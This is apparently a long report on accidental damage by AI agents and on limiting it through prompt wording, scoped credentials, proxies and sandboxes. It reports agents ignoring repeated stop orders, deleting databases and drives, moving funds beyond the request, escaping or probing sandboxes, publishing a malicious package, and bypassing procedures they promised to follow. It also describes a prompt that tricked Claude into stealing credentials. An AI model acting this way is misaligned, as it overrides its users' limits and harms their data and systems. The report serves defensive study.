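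She explained what happened in messages that Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced on his weblog. The same instruction had worked well on a small practice inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in compaction the harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new material. She said the agent lost the instruction to wait during this process.

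The practice inbox was a reasonable test, but it was too small to trigger the process that caused the failure. Nothing outside the model enforced Yue's orders to stop. Over three minutes she asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept issuing commands to clear out everything old.

Yue blamed compaction, but that may not be the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected an instruction telling the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such lines she could find from its settings but might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* treats the case as her report, not as established fact. The difference matters little for the design of the deployment, because an agent with permission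 to read mail but not delete it would have given her the list of suggestions whether or not her instruction survived compaction.

### Counting the accidents

Individual cases can show how an agent's task can lead to a loss, but not how often this happens, so people have turned to collections of cases. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, safety research, the security press and online threads about failures in production. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out cases of damage by agents and sort these into groups, and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, about 5 per cent of the records. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

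Halamish and Tokarev sorted the cases by what happened, with the largest class, real-world damage, divided into four:

| Type of incident | Cases | Share of classified cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails or extra privileges | 59 | 27% |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | 10% |
| Damage: deletion and destruction of code | 65 | 30% |
| Damage: disruption of services or physical systems | 30 | 14% |
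| Damage: silent corruption of data or results | 23 | 11% |
| Damage: financial loss | 19 | 9% |

The cases in the table add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one class, or some of the 218 may have involved attackers, but the study doesn't include an explanation. The shares are therefore only a rough guide.

The shares also do not separate the cases by cause. The study puts deleted databases in the same row whether the deletion followed from a false statement in the prompt, an access token with too many permissions, a model that ignored a clear order, or all of these at once. Halamish and Tokarev write that coding agents working without a confirmation step account for the overwhelming majority of the deletions, but they give no count. They also do not report how often the reviewers agreed with the model's sorting or with one another. It is unknown how many of the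 188 cases began with a mis-specified instruction.

Some of their examples do show the pattern clearly. A user told Claude Code to close one position in a cryptocurrency account, and the agent also moved nearly the whole available balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-pegged currency, into another of the user's wallets. The instruction was narrow, but the agent had access to make transfers as well as trades. Another user left Claude Code unattended for about 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted much of a Windows drive, including programs and personal files. Halamish and Tokarev also cite a press report that an internal agent at Amazon's cloud business chose to delete and recreate part of a production environment, which led to an outage of about 13 hours.

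Other examples fit less well. The collection includes the exposure of 3.7 million customer records by a chatbot at the retailer Sears, but the study itself describes a database left open to the public, which is a configuration mistake rather than an agent's action. The collection also lists three incidents of runaway spending that each cost exactly $47,000. It seems at least as likely that these are versions of one story as that three unrelated bills came to the same amount.

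The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if each session had become safer. No collection counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so we can't calculate an accident rate from the 188. Reporters and users may also have begun to notice and share such stories more often.

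Public complaints rarely record safeguards that worked. If Railway's API had already had its 48-hour delay in April, Crane would have undone the deletion and had no reason to write a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. A collection of such complaints therefore contains many deployments that lacked a particular safeguard and few in which it worked. It can suggest which safeguards were missing when harm occurred, but not how much any safeguard reduces harm, because that would require comparable deployments that had the safeguard.

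Many failures go unreported as well. Halamish and Tokarev believe that leaked secrets and excessive permissions are especially likely to stay private, since a company can fix them quietly or never notice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey of organisations, reports that 47 per cent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and that detection and response took hours or even days. If that figure is even roughly right, a few hundred public cases are a small part of the total. But "security incident" can include attacks and near misses as well as accidents, so the survey does not give the rate of accidents either.

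Both counts come from companies with products to sell. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) presents the dangers of over-helpful agents as the problem behind the company's new product, Agent Guardian. This gives the compilers a reason to prefer a broad definition of an incident and a dramatic version of each one. The cases may still be true, and anyone can look up the public complaints among them.

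Most of the entries also rest on a single account, often a user's complaint to the agent's maker. The PocketOS case was unusual because the supplier, Railway, answered in public within days and the customer then updated his story. If Railway had stayed silent, most people would probably now accept that three months of reservations were permanently lost.

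## How much protection can better wording give?

Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent to change nothing without his permission, and Summer Yue told OpenClaw to wait. Both instructions were clear, and both agents went ahead anyway. Two failures can't show how often clear wording works, but researchers ran several controlled experiments in 2025 and 2026 that can give a better idea.

It makes sense to count the prompt and the model's judgement as one layer of protection. The model judges what is dangerous partly from the prompt's description of its surroundings, so one false sentence there can mislead the judgement that should have caught it. The layer is also probabilistic, so the useful measure is its failure rate.

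### Boundaries as instructions and as claims

Anthropic advises writing a limit as an instruction instead of a factual claim, which matters if someone leaves the network open. If an agent has read "You do not have internet access" and then reaches a website, either the prompt is wrong or the website is part of a simulation, and the prompt itself is evidence for the simulation. Anthropic thinks its false claim may have led the models to question whether the systems they found were real. "You should not access the internet" creates no such conflict, because the instruction still applies when the connection works.

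However, orders are open to interpretation. An agent told to stay off the internet may decide that a simulated internet doesn't count. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". A list of permitted machines leaves less room for such arguments, since an address is either on the list or not.

Here is an invented prompt with the two faults that Anthropic found in its own, a false claim about the internet and no limit on where to look:

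> You are in a simulated network with no internet access. A flag is hidden somewhere in the systems of Company A. Find it.

A version that follows the August advice might read:

> Find the flag on the machine at 10.0.5.20, which stands in for Company A. You may scan, log in to and attack that machine. Do not connect to any other machine, account or website, even one with Company A's name on it. You should not access the internet, even if a connection works or looks simulated. If the machine stops responding, or you cannot find the flag within these limits, stop and report why. We will accept that as a result.

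The new version names the target and the permitted actions, and it rules out the mistake that Claude Opus 4.7 made with a similarly named company. The last two sentences let the agent stop if the task becomes impossible. But better wording doesn't protect against errors in the author's information. If the author mistypes the address and it belongs to a live server, the prompt explicitly instructs the agent to attack that server.

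Anthropic's August advice came without an experiment comparing the two phrasings. The closest evidence comes from its September assessment.

### Reruns with altered transcripts

Anthropic cut off the transcripts of the intrusions shortly before a harmful step, changed part of the text and let the same model continue. Another model then judged whether the harmful action followed. When a rerun lasted several turns, a Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems.

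| Model | Change to the transcript | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None, hints that the internet was real, or hints that it was fake | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of cases, whatever the hint |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated route in 22% |
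| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted scope, as the latest message | Stopped at once in 90% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Accessed the real site in 69%, including 21% with changes, scans or attempts to get past a login |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Accessed the site in 67%, including 17% with the more serious actions |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Accessed the site in 23%, including 2% with the more serious actions |
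| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | Never accessed the site |

The first row comes from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. The hints of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it said that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with publishing about as often as before. If the false claim in the prompt had been the only cause, evidence against that claim should have changed the model's behaviour more.

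Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so it didn't need the record of the company's age. Learning that it had no permission changed its behaviour. This indirectly supports writing boundaries as orders, although the plain factual statement also worked on Mythos 5.

The wording was partly to blame, because the original prompts had no clear statement of scope or permission, and adding one stopped both models in most reruns. But none of the reported changes removed the original false sentence, so we can't tell from the reruns how the models would have behaved without it. The transcripts also contained the model's earlier harmful steps, which may have made it more likely to continue.

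The reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the latest message, but in only 55 per cent when one turn had passed since, and 40 per cent after three. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. A limit stated at the start might hold better, because the agent would not yet have a plan that it had to abandon. But there is some reason to doubt this, because Mythos 5 took harmful actions at a high rate in Anthropic's simulated exercises even though the prompts stated a scope.

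Permission to give up had a large effect on the unreleased research model. When Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target down. Without that permission, the model stayed away from a target when it had clear evidence that the target was real, but it always went looking for another one.

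### When the instruction comes from a trusted user

All of these reruns gave the model some sign that it was overstepping, but there was hardly any in the internal exercise of February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt designed to steal credentials. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that prompt could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 99 per cent.

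Obeying the request looked like good work because it came from Claude's own user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same text would have done the same. Training a model to follow its user more faithfully would not help, and might make the theft succeed more often.

An honest mistake also comes from a trusted user, and it can be even harder to spot, because deleting tables is a normal part of database work, while sending credentials to an outsider is a familiar warning sign. But it can also be easier to spot, because nobody designed it to look harmless, as the researcher did with the prompt. If an engineer tells the agent to wipe server 14 instead of server 41, an agent that checks first could notice customers still connected to server 14. The result of 24 in 25 therefore can't be used as a rate for honest mistakes.

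*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents use such evidence in 64 software and research tasks. In each, a simulated user gave an incomplete or mistaken instruction, but the agent could find the missing requirements in the project. For example, a user whose payments keep timing out asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that most of these customers have already paid, so retrying the payments would charge them twice.

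Eight leading models completed 61 to 83 per cent of the tasks when the instruction listed every requirement. When it listed only some of them, completion rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Models whose standing prompt let them treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first attempt than models told to take it literally. But adding a separate planning phase did not raise the completion rate.

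Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs. In 21, the agent's own test showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In another ten, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. In these runs the agent left work unfinished or wrong without destroying anything. However, an agent that overlooks a double charge in its own test results may well overlook the customers on server 14.

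### Written limits on scope

An agent that looks beyond the literal instruction may also do more than the user wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some live credentials. It used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a passage stating what the user had agreed to.

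Without the passage stating the scope, Claude Code overstepped more often with all three models tested. The rate rose from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1 per cent with GLM-4.6. But the researchers had chosen these scenarios by hand to test this one factor. In a broader set that also varied the files, the style of the request and other details, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A statement of scope seems to help a lot when the limit is the main thing in doubt, but only a little on average.

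The harness around the model made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, attributed 56 per cent of the variation in such behaviour to the harness and 21 per cent to the model.

But the follow-up, *SNARE*, reversed the ranking. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 42.8 per cent of runs in OpenHands and 19.6 per cent in Claude Code. It is therefore fairly clear that the harness matters, but not which harness is safest. *SNARE* counted any unrequested change in the set of files as a violation. It also used scenarios selected to provoke overstepping, so its overall rate, 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, does not indicate how often agents overstep in everyday use.

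### Written rules in long tasks

A model can become less likely to follow a prohibition during a long conversation, even if the harness never deletes it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a fictional server fault under eight formatting rules. Some rules were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and others were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points.

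Mistral Large 3 always included the incident number, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent of trials at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have thought the model was still following the rules. Two of the other three models with detailed data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any conversation length. Repeating the rules in time restored compliance, and a harness could repeat them automatically.

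A rule about bullet points is a weak stand-in for a rule against deleting databases. A model may give the more serious rule more weight, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether such rules fade at the same rate as formatting rules. In related work, *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that agents' refusals of harmful requests shifted unpredictably as the context grew longer.

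Other parts of a prompt can also weaken a prohibition. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three tasks that were impossible without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to release a new version of some software, but the release manager had not approved it. The agent could always stop and report the problem. The researchers then added a line urging the agent to finish the task, and up to six reminders to keep going. Across four models, the violation rate rose from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent. In the one commercial model, it rose from zero to 27.1 per cent.

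People often add such encouragement because it makes agents finish more work, but it may weaken a safety rule elsewhere in the same prompt. Lee and colleagues also told agents to note the reason for each decision. In a comparison of three models, this reduced violations from 51.4 to 35.4 per cent, but one of the three broke the rules just as often as before, even though it wrote the notes every time.

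An agent's promise to follow a rule gives little assurance that it will. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow a set procedure in all ten trials and bypassed it every time. None of the six models tested followed the procedure under the standard wording. Compliance rose to 75 per cent after Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible. However, Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and the same models complied 97 per cent of the time when the rule was to keep an audit trail.

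### Asking before acting

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask about it. *ClarEval* (2026), a test built from coding problems with missing goals, missing premises or ambiguous terms, found that most agents had no systematic way to do this. They had particular trouble with ambiguous terms and often asked questions inefficiently.

Training can also discourage questions. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released had missed the practice on legitimate obstacles, and its training had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Because the two changes came together, nobody can say how much the penalty contributed to the model's later recklessness.

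Questions from the user may be more reliable than questions from the agent. When someone asked Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, it always conceded that it had none, but it raised ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in their three open models. The agents were still under pressure to finish, but their violation rate fell to 41.7 per cent when a simulated user asked them at each checkpoint to justify their latest action. When the user said "I trust you" instead, the rate was 65.3 per cent, about the same as with no user.

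Asking also works only if the user knows the answer, and better training can't change that. An engineer who believes that server 14 is the right machine will say yes to "Shall I wipe server 14?" A more useful question would mention the customers connected to it, but the agent would have to find them before it could ask.

### The value of wording and training

A few extra sentences take almost no effort to write, and they can cover cases that a fixed rule can't. If a network rule lets an agent use a university's server, for example, the agent's judgement can still keep it from breaking into it. Statements of scope, repeated prohibitions and permission to stop all reduced harmful behaviour in at least some experiments.

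Training may give more protection than better wording. In simulated coding tasks that an agent could not finish inside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic also gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 extra training in respecting boundaries. Its average score for biased reasoning (1 is best, 10 is worst) fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

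But the improvement is uneven. When Anthropic replayed the moment Mythos 5 committed to its malicious package, Opus 5 held back every time. It almost never held back at the moment when the research model began attacking its neighbours. An operator who tested only the first case would have been badly misled about the second.

Even a reminder that works 90 per cent of the time will fail many times over a long run of work. These failures may also cluster, because companies reuse prompts, as Anthropic did with its false statement about the internet. To correct that statement, somebody would have had to know that the network was open. Jer Crane could not have warned his agent about the token at PocketOS either, because he did not know that the token could delete a volume.

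## How do scoped credentials limit the damage?

If the token the PocketOS agent found had allowed only changes to web domains, Railway would have refused to delete the volume, even if nobody had foreseen the mistake.

A service such as Railway receives a request and a credential, but not the user's instruction or the agent's reasons. If the credential is genuine and permits the operation, the service carries it out. Most credentials on the web are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. The service therefore handles a request based on a misunderstanding the same way as a sensible one, and an error can do as much damage as the token allows.

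Tokens often allow far more than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. With a common type of GitHub token, an agent can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, an agent needs only two tools, both read-only.

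### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is permission that a program holds regardless of its current task. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for anyone on its list. An agent running in an engineer's terminal usually has this authority over everything the engineer's account can reach. It never has to state which permission it is using or for which task.

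A capability is a token that both names an object and permits a specific operation on it. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* uses an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, to show why combining the two matters.

Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy does not mention the user's motive, but an honest mistake would have destroyed the records too.

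Hardy found nothing wrong with the code that wrote the output. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in the directory, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. He considered having the compiler check file names, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some requests to write there were legitimate. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a token for the output file instead of a name, and would have had no token for the billing file because they had no right to write to it.

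An agent is a deputy too, because it carries out a user's request with credentials that may come from somebody else. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes agents that held individual employees' credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found a similar fault in many servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. These servers reuse an earlier authorisation without checking who is making the new request.

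Models are not good at keeping these sources of authority apart by themselves, and a service that checks a capability does not rely on them to do so. *SudoBench* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. On the confused-deputy pairs, the models handled both requests correctly only 4.9 per cent of the time. Listing the permissions in the prompt raised this to 51.8 per cent, but extra context also made models too cautious. In a related test that labelled the source of each instruction, they passed 91 per cent of the cases that called for a refusal but only 58 per cent of those that called for action.

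### Choices in the design of a token

The simplest restriction is to let the agent read but not write. Anthropic writes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more widely than one that can change live data. Reading still carries a risk if the agent can send data elsewhere. One intermediate option is a folder setting in Anthropic's Claude Cowork that lets the agent write files but not delete them, though the agent can still overwrite them.

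A token can also be limited to certain resources, such as one repository, or to one environment, such as staging. For the summary of open issues, GitHub offers a read-only token for that repository. But Parkinson and colleagues point out that the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

Expiry limits how long a forgotten or copied token remains useful. GitHub can issue apps tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. An agent could still complete a nine-second deletion within that hour, so tokens also need narrow permissions. Expiry helps more with lingering authority, the term *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses for permission that outlasts the part of the task that justified it. In the paper's example, a coding agent needs a second file for only one step of a change. The proposed system, PORTICO, grants access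 for that step and then withdraws it, whereas an ordinary allowlist would leave the file open for the whole run.

Another choice is whether the agent should have its own identity or use the user's. If it uses the user's login, the service's logs may not show which of them acted, and cancelling the login also locks out the user. A separate identity avoids both problems and can have fewer rights than the user. But if it has rights the user lacks, it recreates the confused deputy problem, so NVIDIA advises matching the agent's permissions to those of the person using it. Anthropic regards the question as open and expects the answer to be a blend of both approaches. When several agents share a task, each may need its own permissions, and *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that a single policy for the whole task cannot provide them.

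The owner also needs a way to revoke access. Miller and colleagues describe a method that dates from 1974. Alice gives Bob access to a forwarder rather than to the resource itself. The forwarder passes his requests on, and Alice keeps a switch that turns it off. Turning it off also cuts off anyone Bob has shared his access with.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

An agent that delegates work to another agent should be able to pass on less authority than it has, but never more. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduced the standard example of a token that allows this, called a macaroon. Its holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued the token.

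They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose a storage service has a secret key *K* and issues a token with a random identifier *n*. Two restrictions then produce this chain:

```
s0 = HMAC(K, n)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "chunks 100 to 500 only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "reading only")
```

The final token contains *n*, the two caveats and *s2*, but not *s0* or *s1*. When it arrives with a request, the service uses *K* to recompute the chain, compares the result with *s2*, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat. The holder can add a caveat by using *s2* as the next key. To remove "reading only", the holder would need *s1*, which they cannot recover from *s2*. Adding a later expiry date has no effect because the earlier date still applies.

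A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that an audit system has approved the request. For an agent, the harness should add the caveats and pass on only the restricted token, since an agent that can find the original can use it to avoid the restrictions. The service that receives the token must also support macaroons, and few will do so without a common format. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

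### Keeping the credential outside the sandbox

An agent can use a credential without holding it if its requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic. The agent's code sends the proxy a request that contains no credential. The proxy checks the destination and the operation against its rules, attaches the real credential if they pass, and forwards the request. It then returns the result without the credential. As with Alice's forwarder, an operator can end the agent's access by switching off the proxy.

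NVIDIA's security testers could often get an agent to reveal secrets in the chat, even where network controls stopped it from sending them out directly. This is a practical reason to scope an agent's credentials.

But the agent can still use the key for anything the proxy permits. If the rules allow deletions in a database, the proxy will attach the credential to a mistaken deletion too. The proxy also becomes a more serious point of failure, because it may hold the keys for many services. Parkinson and colleagues consider the servers that provide an agent's tools potentially hostile because such a server can use the full scope of any credential it holds.

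Claude Cowork, which does office work on a user's desktop computer, combines several of these measures. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, while the user's credentials stay in the real computer's password store, the keychain. For each session, the virtual machine receives a separate token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's login. A proxy inside the virtual machine blocks any request to Anthropic's interface that doesn't carry that session's token, so the agent cannot use a key it has found in a file instead.

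### Redesigning access to a staging database

Suppose an engineer at the retailer asks an agent to "tidy the staging database". The agent currently runs in her terminal, where it can use the administrator's token for the hosting account. If it guesses wrong about what counts as untidy, it could delete the staging database, the production database and the backups.

She actually wants to clear out old test orders and expired login sessions. The agent needs to read and delete rows in two tables, so its permissions could be as follows:

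| Part of the system | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| `test_orders` and `expired_sessions` in staging | Read all rows, and delete rows more than 90 days old |
| Other tables in staging | Nothing |
| Production database | Nothing, because the agent's login does not exist there |
| Backups and hosting account | Nothing |
| The login itself | Belongs to the agent, accepts new sessions for one hour, and can be cancelled without affecting the engineer |

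The database enforces the 90-day limit itself. If the two tables contain 50,000 rows, of which 31,000 are more than 90 days old, the agent can delete at most those 31,000. These examples show what would happen if she gave it a wrong instruction:

| Wrong instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| "Production is only a copy, so tidy that too." | Production rejects the login. |
| "Drop every table that nobody has used this month." | The database refuses, because the agent can delete only rows. |
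| "Delete test orders more than 9 days old," when she meant 90 | Only orders more than 90 days old are deleted. |
| "Clear the old sessions," when she meant the old orders | The wrong rows are deleted. |
| "Delete the old test orders," although a colleague needs them on Monday | The colleague's data is deleted. |

The last two instructions do harm within the permitted scope. Issuing a separate token for each table would prevent the mix-up between tables only if she picked the right token despite having written the wrong instruction. No permission on these tables would reveal the colleague's plans for Monday.

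Details of the database can also undermine the design. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, deleting a row can automatically delete linked rows in other tables, even if the agent has no permission to touch those tables. PostgreSQL also checks password expiry only at login, so an open session can outlast the hour unless somebody closes it. And if the "staging" database holds live orders because of an earlier set-up mistake, the token will allow the agent to delete them.

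### Stray tokens and coarse scopes

The new login offers little protection if the administrator's token is still on the engineer's laptop. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in code repositories, settings files, command histories and environment variables (values the operating system makes available to running programs). Command-line tools often save credentials in predictable places. The engineer should run the agent somewhere without her files and revoke any old tokens that nobody needs. NVIDIA recommends using a token broker, a service that issues a short-lived, narrow token for each task, and revoking the token as soon as the task is done.

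Often the service does not offer a token that fits the task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their programming interfaces. One task was to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One permission that allows this covers 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The alternative is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. Neither contains the other, so there is no single smallest sufficient permission. The better choice depends on whether the operator worries more about damaged or leaked data.

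Xu found no single smallest set of permissions for about 30 to 33 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and for 3.2 per cent of comparable tasks at Google. Xu generated these tasks from the structure of the permission tables, so the figures do not show how often real agents meet the problem. Microsoft's risk ratings would not always help an operator choose between permissions. For one task, Microsoft gives the same rating to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses programs send requests to) and one that reaches 11.

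A proxy can make up for a coarse scope by holding the broad token and forwarding only the operations the task needs. Somebody then has to write and maintain the forwarding rules, and an error in them restores some of the access the proxy was meant to remove.

### Needs that change during a task

If an agent turns out to need more permissions than it has, it keeps asking for them, and users tend to approve broad increases so they can get on with their work.

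Asking a model to set the permissions does not solve this. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises a test called AuthBench, in which leading models withheld access that a task required and granted access that it did not need. Users may not do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without a professional software background tried three forms of control, and the policies they wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either alternative.

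Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small set of permissions and borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and the amount would rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. The system would multiply this amount by 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the combination that the agent has already held or is requesting in that session. With one of the three elements the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system would refuse the third. Because the session keeps its history, an agent that has read private data could not escape the rule by giving up its permission to read. This would limit the damage from a mis-specified instruction, though Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work.

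Finer limits can also reduce harm inside the permitted scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should cover the details of a request, such as the recipient or the amount, as well as the choice of tool. A payments agent might then be limited to paying known suppliers up to a set sum, though it could still pay the wrong supplier.

### How much excess access do agents have?

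Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of deployed agents with more access than they need. The clearest numbers are for other software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, and a company's analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Agents often inherit access from systems like these, so many probably have too much.

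Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system functions, though many may have needed them. *SkillScope* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, for actions beyond the user's task. It found such actions on a substantial scale and traced them mainly to the skills' written instructions, so a review of the code alone would miss many of them.

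Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. In a test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30 per cent of cases.

### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet settled how organisations should identify agents and grant them authority. The February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate workable methods. NIST has since started a series of blog posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, October 2026).

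Guidance on tokens in general is more advanced. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

NIST also writes that systems can already issue tightly scoped tokens, but that broad access based on a person's or program's role persists. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, says the infrastructure for fine-grained access is still maturing. An operator can therefore give an agent its own narrow database login now, but may have to wait for an outside service to offer equally narrow access.

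## How do sandboxes and network controls work, and where do they leak?

A scoped credential limits an agent only at services that check credentials. A sandbox can protect resources that don't check them, such as the files on an engineer's laptop or a web form that anyone can submit, like the Philadelphia police's tip form.

### Kinds of isolation

To open a file or connect to a network, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main kinds of isolation differ in how much of the kernel the agent's code shares with the host, the computer it runs on.

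| Kind of isolation | What it separates from the host | What the agent's code still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Files and networks that the rules put off limits | The kernel, and every file the rules leave readable |
| Container | Its own view of files, running programs and networks | The kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The same, plus a substitute kernel that handles most requests | A small part of the real kernel |
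| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The hardware, and any folders the owner chooses to share |

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the operating system enforces on a program and everything it starts. A user on Cursor's forum described an agent that left its project and deleted the Documents folder. A rule that allowed writing only in the project folder would have prevented the deletion.

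Sharing a kernel hardly matters for a simple mistake like that, because a misdirected delete command doesn't exploit a kernel bug. It matters more when an agent tries to escape its container. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. In a virtual machine, the agent would also have to break the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine and isolates it from the host.

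Virtual machines also vary in strength. According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, their security depends heavily on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates devices such as disks and screens. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a test in which a model built for cybersecurity work broke out of off-the-shelf virtual machines. The tester blamed the large number of features open to attack. A reader's comment quotes what appears to be the same tester as saying that the agent froze the computer but did not escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine with most of those features removed. Firecracker can start in under 125 milliseconds, so it is also light enough to give each task its own machine.

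*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) stresses that a sandbox of any kind protects only against actions that pass through it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox, like the one in Codex, covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and tool servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, the operator has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program.

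### The path of an outbound request

Suppose the retailer asks its agent to find out why the supplier's invoices arrive late, without limiting where it may look. The retailer has set a default-deny policy, which blocks every outside connection except those on a list, here only the retailer's own accounting service.

The agent decides to look at the supplier's server and runs a command to connect to it. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, only a channel to a proxy on the host, so a command that tries to connect without the proxy fails. If the command uses the proxy, the proxy reads the name of the requested server, finds that it isn't on the list, and refuses the connection. The agent's reason for connecting and the retailer's wording of the task don't affect the result.

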